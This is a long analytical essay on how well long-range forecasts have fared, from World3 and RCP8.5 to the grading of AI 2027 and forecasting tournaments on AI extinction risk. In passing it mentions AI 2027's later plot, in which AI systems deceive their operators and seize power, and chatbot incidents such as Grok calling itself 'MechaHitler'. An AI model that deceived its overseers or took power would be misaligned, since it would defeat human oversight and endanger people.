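- In "stabilized world", people also change their priorities and welfare stays high.

For each run, she measured the gap from the latest real figure, the gap from the real rate of change, and the typical gap over the whole period. As rough guides, she allowed 20% on the first and third measures and 50% on the second. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), the thesis behind the article, written under her earlier name, reports that all four runs fitted closely. The double-resources and technology runs fitted best, followed by business as usual and then stabilized world.

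Several variables differ significantly between the runs only after 2020, so on data up to 2019 the likelihood ratio between the runs was close to 1. Branderhorst could not distinguish the double-resources run, which ends in collapse, from the technology run, which does not, and she writes that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

The close fit is evidence against the claim that the model had already failed, but it is weaker evidence for the predicted downturn. The modellers had last adjusted World3 to real data in 1990, and Herrington scaled her measures to match the model's values in that year wherever the units differed. Her comparison therefore tests about three decades of mostly steady trends, and simply extending those trends from 1990 might have worked well too. Neither she nor Turner could test the downturn, because its predicted date had not yet arrived.

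### Shell's oil scenarios

The standard success story of scenario planning is that Shell foresaw the 1973 oil crisis. Arab producers cut supplies that October, during their war with Israel, and by early 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack had correctly expected a disruption, but it came well before 1975, the date in his team's scenarios.

James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, also expected trouble. In April 1973 he published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" in *Foreign Affairs*. If people who did not use scenarios reached the same conclusion, the episode is weak evidence for the method.

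Wack cared more about whether the scenarios changed his managers' decisions, and the evidence that they did is even weaker. The best-known account is his own. A test would have to compare Shell's investments in 1973 with those of other oil companies and rule out other reasons Shell might have done better. It would also have to count the Shell scenarios that never came to anything, because the 1973 story became famous for turning out well and we can't estimate a success rate from it.

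### A climate scenario that became the expected future

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future emissions. It gave them no probabilities and described them as equally sound. In 2001 it used them to project that the world would warm 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers could do little with such a range unless they knew how likely the top of it was. If the experts refused to estimate that, he argued, users, who knew less, would make their own guesses. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists normally get probabilities from repeated observations, whereas history happens only once, and that emissions also depend on choices people have yet to make. They thought a number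 from an expert panel would hide the uncertainty. That same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C.

The next generation of scenarios, in 2011, consisted of four "representative concentration pathways". RCP8.5, the highest, was named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios in the literature, and said that the pathways were not forecasts. But the other three all involved some limit on emissions, so researchers who wanted to show a world without climate policy could only use RCP8.5. Many of them called it "business as usual", and readers took its warming of nearly 5°C as the expected outcome.

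In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers, again in *Nature*, to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. That outcome would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and they estimated warming under current policies at around 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and argued that it remained the best match until the middle of the century. Defenders also pointed out that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could add greenhouse gases that the pathways leave out.

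The 1% match is less impressive than it sounds because, as with World3, pathways that would end the century very far apart had hardly separated by 2020. The second-closest pathway, about 7% too low, was RCP2.6, the one with the strongest climate policy. The later parts of the pathways depend on the future of coal and on policy, and Hausfather and Peters had the better argument about both. The IPCC's 2021 report still attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but it did say that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5's was now considered low.

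RCP8.5 was also a conditional forecast. It described a world without climate policies or cheap solar power, so outcomes in a world that adopted both can't refute it. It can still be useful for testing whether a sea wall would hold in a bad case, but a council that budgets for it as the expected case needs to know how probable it is. Schneider was right that users would supply a probability themselves. A panel in 2001 might not have supplied a good one, though, since it would have had to foresee how cheap solar power became.

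### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

Philip Tetlock's long study of expert judgment included a small set of probability forecasts for up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region secede.

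Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters, and both groups with two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other predicts the event's actual frequency in every case, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table shows average Brier scores, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Subject and horizon | No change | True frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
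|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists.

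The scores rise over time partly because the events become more common over a longer period and so harder to predict, so it helps to compare each score with the true-frequency rule. On borders, forecasters beat that rule by roughly a third at 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists beat it by two-thirds at 10 years and still by half at 25. Accuracy therefore fell over longer periods, but how fast it fell depended on the subject.

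The result is based on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons, and the study counts five successes because it asked about two of them in both years. Participants had to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". They think it shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but warn against sweeping conclusions.

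They also tested whether people understood how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more gave later estimates lower than this formula implies, although the formula assumes constant risk.

The questions about nuclear war show how a good record can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no weapon was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who gave it 1% and 10% get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81,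 but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3.

### How far the record applies to AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated AI predictions going back to the 1950s and found that experts and non-experts alike tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That range is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster will have moved on by then. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, cites their analysis for the poor record of experts who try to offer guidance about AI. But the 95 predictions were the ones somebody happened to find, not a random sample, and some are still open, since a prediction of "20 years" made in 2012 can't be marked wrong until 2032.

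None of these cases yields a success rate that a reader could apply to an AI scenario. Forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened, but Convergence Analysis points out that many questions about AI risk have no clear set of similar events. Albright's 80% for computing looks like the closest to a usable success rate, but most of it concerned the spread of machines and networks. Another forecast from 1964, in Muehlhauser's collection, was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction today. They think trends in computing power help with prediction because they follow from the economics of hardware, but say that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI against which to calibrate the rest. *AI 2027* makes both kinds of prediction, the first about the size of Agent-1's training run and the second about superhuman AI. If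 Wise's finding about effects still holds, the scenario's political predictions deserve less trust than its technological ones.

It is also unclear how the time horizons of older forecasts compare with those of AI forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear arsenals because they change slowly. If AI develops as quickly as *AI 2027* predicted, a forecast for three years ahead may be as hard as one about borders in 25 years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread like electricity, the older record is a better guide. How much a reader should learn from that record therefore depends partly on how fast AI will develop and spread, which the two sides disagree about.

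## AI scenarios graded against events

A few AI scenarios are now old enough for readers to check their early parts against events. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 and led the writing of another, *AI 2027*. People deciding how seriously to take *AI 2027* often start with how accurate the 2021 scenario has been.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It has one instalment for each year from 2022 to 2026. He told Collier that he wrote each instalment as a plausible continuation of the one before and never expected every detail to come true (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

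In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 predictions from the scenario's instalments for 2022 to 2024.

| Instalment | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 (54%) were right. (The evaluation gives totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, but its rows add up to 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong.) The share that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The reader spent about an hour marking the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

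These counts mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something generally known in 2021 to 5 for a claim with no trend behind it, and gave every wrong prediction at least a 3. Three correct predictions stood out: that in 2023 AI companies would earn back a model's training cost within about a year, that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024. Collier counts the last as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. Both verdicts are defensible, since Kokotajlo put no number on "substantially".

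He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse, and the evaluation found that none of the seven factories opened since 2022 could make the most advanced chips. He predicted that American controls on chip exports to China would begin in 2024, but they began in 2022. He also thought that AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research.

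Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about society. He thought that by 2026 AI propaganda and censorship would have driven liberals and conservatives onto entirely separate online services. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", but also that the real amount of AI propaganda could be anywhere between what he described and almost nothing. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so even calling this a miss is partly a guess, which is a common problem with claims about influence and persuasion. The evaluator had the impression that the technical predictions did better than the social ones, as Wise found for much older predictions.

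How impressive Kokotajlo's correct predictions are depends on whom he is compared with. Most people in 2021 had never talked to an AI system, and Collier says that few were predicting the revenue of 2023. But Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic read the story when it came out and thought it seemed about right. He predicted model sizes by extending trends from the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI. The story's success is strong evidence that people close to the technology understood where it was going better than the public did, but weaker evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts better than other insiders.

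Collier asked him how much his record should make her trust *AI 2027*, and he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* extends fewer years ahead than his first scenario but covers more technical change. The first scenario followed AI from predicting text to holding conversations, reasoning in writing and acting as an agent. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, systems that learn continually, new designs and then an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

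### The status of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. Their most likely year was 2027, but their medians could be later, because the most likely year can still have a low probability when the rest is spread over decades. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable, suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a one in five chance that AI would move at least that quickly.

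The *AI 2027* writers did not expect most of the story's details to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland tells Filan that they tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. For the main developments, they chose what they thought most likely, but they gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems acquire.

Lifland also explains why choosing the most likely event at each step may not produce the most realistic story. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of some drastic event. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome every month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%, so a realistic story should probably include one, even though the writer can't know which or when. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few such events.

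### How the writers graded it

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their marks for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They describe the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it or going somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

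They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For 15 quantitative ones they calculated a pace multiplier.

Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half the weight goes to computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to combine the predictions within each category, then average the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. In a hypothetical case where the seven computing predictions scored 1.0 and the eight others scored 0.5, the plain average would be 11 / 15, or 73%. If the eight others formed four categories of two, computing would be one category in five, and the average across categories would be 60%.

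They prefer categories because they are much less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies will buy. This is a good reason, and the choice lowered their own grade. Still, the headline figure of 65% depends too much on the choice of weights to be treated as a measurement. Equally careful people could choose weights that give anything from 58% to 84%.

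The choice changes the projected dates. In the story, "takeoff", the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 84% it would start in about May 2027, and at 58% in about April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that pace would put the start of takeoff in August 2027.

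Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is close to what Kokotajlo expected. *AI 2027* reaches human-level AI in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. His median at the time was 2028, or about 39 months away, which implies a pace of 69%. Lifland's and Larsen's medians of 2031 imply 36%. Events in 2025 were slower than the scenario but faster than the average pace that two of its three main writers expected. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the writers, because they also expected progress to slow later and so should have expected a faster-than-average start.

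### Coding scores, money and research speed

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs in software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. At the end of the year it was 81%, still short of the mid-year prediction. Respondents to a forecasting survey also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year.

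OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion for the story's leading company. Its market value was well behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June, as in the story. Lifland later put valuation at 44% of the story's pace and the average of valuation and revenue at 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue.

Revenue has since moved closer to the scenario's forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. *AI 2027* forecast $55 billion for the end of 2026. Valuations are harder to grade because the scenario's writers had not specified which price would count. They predicted that the leading company would be worth $1 trillion in April 2026. OpenAI's official valuation that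 spring was $852 billion, while private trading in its shares and Anthropic's implied slightly more than $1 trillion. Lifland used the private-market prices and judged the prediction about on trend, but by official valuations the milestone was late.

Research speed matters most to the plot because the intelligence explosion depends on it. *AI 2027* defines "uplift" as how much faster AI software research goes with AI than without, and puts it at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. This prediction did badly in the February grading. Second Thoughts, a newsletter that examined the scenario in 2026, interpreted the writers' figure to mean that uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. It argued that the overall 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres, which have little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world.

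Kokotajlo replied that the figure is low because he and his colleagues had lowered their estimate of where uplift started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story had research speed rising from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal, and the writers later decide that it was 1.0 at the start and is 1.25 now. Uplift has risen by 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted pace. But if they measure from the original starting point of 1.2, it has risen by only 0.05, and the grade is 17%. Kokotajlo is right that the low grade doesn't mean progress has nearly stopped. The lower starting point still matters, because research has further to go before it reaches the speeds the rest of the story depends on.

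The measurements are also poor. In a survey at Anthropic, the median member of technical staff reported coding twice as fast, but METR's earlier trial had shown that such impressions can be unreliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that doubling the speed of coding would speed up research by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

Better evidence arrived on 5 November 2026, when METR reported on four of its researchers' 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If that is right, the item that looked worst in February is close to the story's 1.9 times. But progress on tests is not the same as research speed, METR studied only one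 company, and outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### One time horizon, two grades

METR also measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of programming task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. The project graded the horizon at an 80% success rate and found it moving at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace.

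Both grades use the same data but compare it with different predictions. The writers had shared a graph alongside *AI 2027* with a curve for the horizon, and they later found an error in the curve. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. They then took a typical path from the model behind the graph, which reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, as the story does. This path rises more slowly, and progress ran at 1.04 times its pace. They think their newer model would have given a grade somewhere in between if they had had it in April 2025.

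The writers reported both figures, which was fair. The 0.66 figure is the right score for *AI 2027* as a public forecast, because readers saw the erroneous curve and could not have known about the other. The 1.04 figure helps judge whether the reasoning behind the curve was sound. Neither is a clean test, because the writers chose the second curve after seeing some of the results. They could have avoided this problem by publishing a short table of horizons and dates with the story.

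Even a grade of 1.04 provides little evidence about 2027, because the forecast depends on how the curve bends later. In the original model, Lifland gave a 45% chance to an exponential curve, on which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, and 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling is quicker than the last. He now gives the superexponential curve 90%. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon effectively infinite, and that an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

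The date depends heavily on how much quicker each doubling is than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 99% as long, they take 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400 months, more than 33 years. Yet the first five doublings take about 16 months in the fast case and 20 in the slow one, so a forecaster with a year or two of noisy data could hardly tell them apart. The project's newer model measures progress by computing power and better algorithms rather than by calendar time, but it has the same difficulty.

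In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon has "huge weaknesses" for predicting when AI will automate coding. Nobody knows how long a horizon automating coding requires, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The update added coding uplift and revenue as alternative measures. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). That may have been sensible, but it brought his predicted date forward without any change in the measured trend.

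The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon two or three times shorter than METR's and finds no sign that this gap is growing quickly. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work lags far behind the charts and that the gap widens every month. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, progress could be on *AI 2027*'s schedule in METR's tests but well behind it in the research that is supposed to set off the intelligence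 explosion. Anthropic, where METR found the faster progress, has not released comparable data.

### How much the grades count for

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, so the grades may be biased. They published every quantitative prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, and chose the averaging method that gave them the worse score. They had more freedom in grading the qualitative claims. *AI 2027* said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted this, and a footnote in the scenario excludes behaviour that users deliberately prompt, so Kokotajlo and Lifland left the prediction undecided. They had also expected OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate that the real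 leader was at most two months ahead. A reader objected that they didn't name the real leader, which makes the new estimate hard to check.

Other claims deserve little credit because they were easy to make. The description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025, as the writers admit, and so was much of the description of unreliable AI agents. The compute predictions were harder, but people who reject the rest of the scenario accepted them. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, dismisses the scenario as guesswork yet calls its forecast of computing power basically reasonable. The seven compute predictions therefore hardly distinguish his view from the writers', which is another reason not to let them dominate the average.

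Outsiders have reached broadly similar results with different methods. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the mid-2025 predictions about a month late and noted that these were the easiest to verify. A month's delay after five or six months means events were moving at roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace, at which an event due in January 2027 would come about five months late. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. It describes this as roughly in line with the writers' own grading, but the 51% is the share of predictions doing well, while the writers' figure is a speed.

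The tracker also found that hacking ability arrived about a year early while scores on SWE-bench were late, a difference that a single multiplier hides. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, which *AI 2027* expected of its Agent-2 in early 2027. If dangerous abilities come before the gains in research speed that were supposed to produce them, the scenario is wrong about the order of events as well as the pace, and the writers' third step should then count this as a departure from the path. Their method doesn't specify how serious departures must be to abandon the scenario, or how low the multiplier must be to count as failure.

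So far the writers have used the multiplier to move their dates both later and earlier. Their forecasts moved later during 2025. In early 2026, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo gave human-level AI only about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion now looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

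This makes it hard to accuse them of endlessly pushing the date back, but large swings within a year suggest that the date depends heavily on a few recent observations. Zvi (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the move was in the right direction but still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and says much of the METR news should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies.

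The hardest objection concerns what comes after the graded chapters. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work, and success in the first story doesn't imply the second. The link between them is a separate forecast of how fast AI would improve itself, and Lunt took one step of it apart. To estimate how long researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the writers considered four cases:

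| Case | Probability | Years without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The coder is already nearly good enough | 15% | 0 |
| The missing skills need no more computing power than the coder did | 25% | 2 |
| The missing skills need more computing power | 30% | 5 |
| The gap needs new science | 30% | 5 |

The average is 3.5 years, which the writers shorten to about four months by assuming that superhuman coders greatly speed up research. Lunt objects that all the inputs are intuition, and that probabilities so close to 25% each suggest the writers had little idea which case was most likely. Nothing that happened in 2025 bears directly on these estimates or on the later plot, in which AI systems deceive the people who run them and take power. Such systems could be dangerous or safe regardless of whether the benchmark predictions came true on time.

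Lifland told Second Thoughts that plenty of evidence could separate the explosive view from slower ones before strong AGI arrives, though people would have to collect it carefully and might not change their minds even then. Second Thoughts had written that the views "do not diverge" before that point and changed this to "do not diverge much". Revenue is one kind of evidence that needs such care. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat soaring revenue as a sign that AI is already useful in real businesses. Second Thoughts agrees that revenue is extraordinarily high for so young a technology, but finds it surprisingly low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores suggest. Both sides can keep citing the same figure in support of their views unless each says in advance what revenue it would expect.

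*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that, like *AI 2027*, expected AGI by 2027. It finds three major claims on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The *AI 2027* team lists what it will watch in 2026, including research speed, revenue and the time horizon, but doesn't say what results would change its forecast. In February the team said that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

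### A sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027

Lunt, a programmer, also published dated predictions, because he thought he would need them to gloat at Christmas 2027. He expects language models to plateau. He thinks they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, and bad at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. He blames their design, because he says a model such as GPT-3 passes each word through 96 layers and then wipes its working memory before starting on the next. That overstates the problem, since these models keep and reuse intermediate results from earlier words, although each new word still gets a fixed number of steps.

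The table shows how some of his predictions stood in November 2026, with more than a year to run.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can work unsupervised for much longer, especially on simple, well-specified tasks | Already true on METR's tests |
| AI can beat a wide variety of video games that it hasn't played before | Partly true, since Claude models have finished two Pokémon games |
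| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Going badly, if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled |
| AI is still not meaningfully improving itself | Doubtful for the same reason, but "meaningfully" has no definition |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Disputed: METR's early trial supports him, Anthropic's staff survey does not |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | True so far |
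| Models still reason in text rather than in "neuralese", a richer internal code | Open: *AI 2027* has the switch in March 2027 |
| Nobody can make a 2025-quality video game in a month by July 2027, as *AI 2027* has it | Open |

The Pokémon results come from *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which another forecaster scored predictions about that year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. That forecaster had given AI less chance than Lunt had of playing so well by the end of the year, so the results count in Lunt's favour, even though he is the sceptic.

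Lunt's main argument has held up less well than his list of predictions suggests. Most of the predictions are that something won't happen by a certain date, and many people who expect rapid progress would agree with several of them. His view differs from theirs in expecting a plateau, and the evidence since he wrote points the other way. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him, and whether "nothing particularly scary happens" came true will depend on who is asked. His predictions about neuralese and video games are better tests, because *AI 2027* dates both developments to the first seven months of 2027 and Lunt expects neither by the end of that year.

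## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on long-run AI risk

Grading a scenario shows how well one small team predicted the next few years. In tournaments and surveys, many people who disagree about the long run answer the same questions, which can show whether learning the near-term answers would settle their disagreement. So far, near-term questions have settled very little of it. Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is a researcher.

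### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions covered timeframes ranging from the next few years to 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

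The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts about the near future were often closer. Experts expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

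Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. He thought even a clever person would need more than a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, to absorb them.

### Near-term accuracy and views on extinction

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

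| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single result.

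The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

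Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

FRI also found that the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, so a reader can't use accuracy on the first 38 questions to choose between 3% and 0.38%. This is a weak test, though, because the accuracy score mixes AI benchmarks with matters such as the price of hydrogen. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

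### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tried a longer discussion among fewer people. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and well-informed generalists, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

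The sceptical and concerned participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people survive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate itself, and of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

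Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either, because each side could state the other's best arguments. The concerned participants correctly said that sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong and that killing everybody is hard. The sceptics accurately described the other side's view that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) was an unsolved problem that companies had commercial reasons to neglect.

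The groups agreed much more about the far future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed most on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

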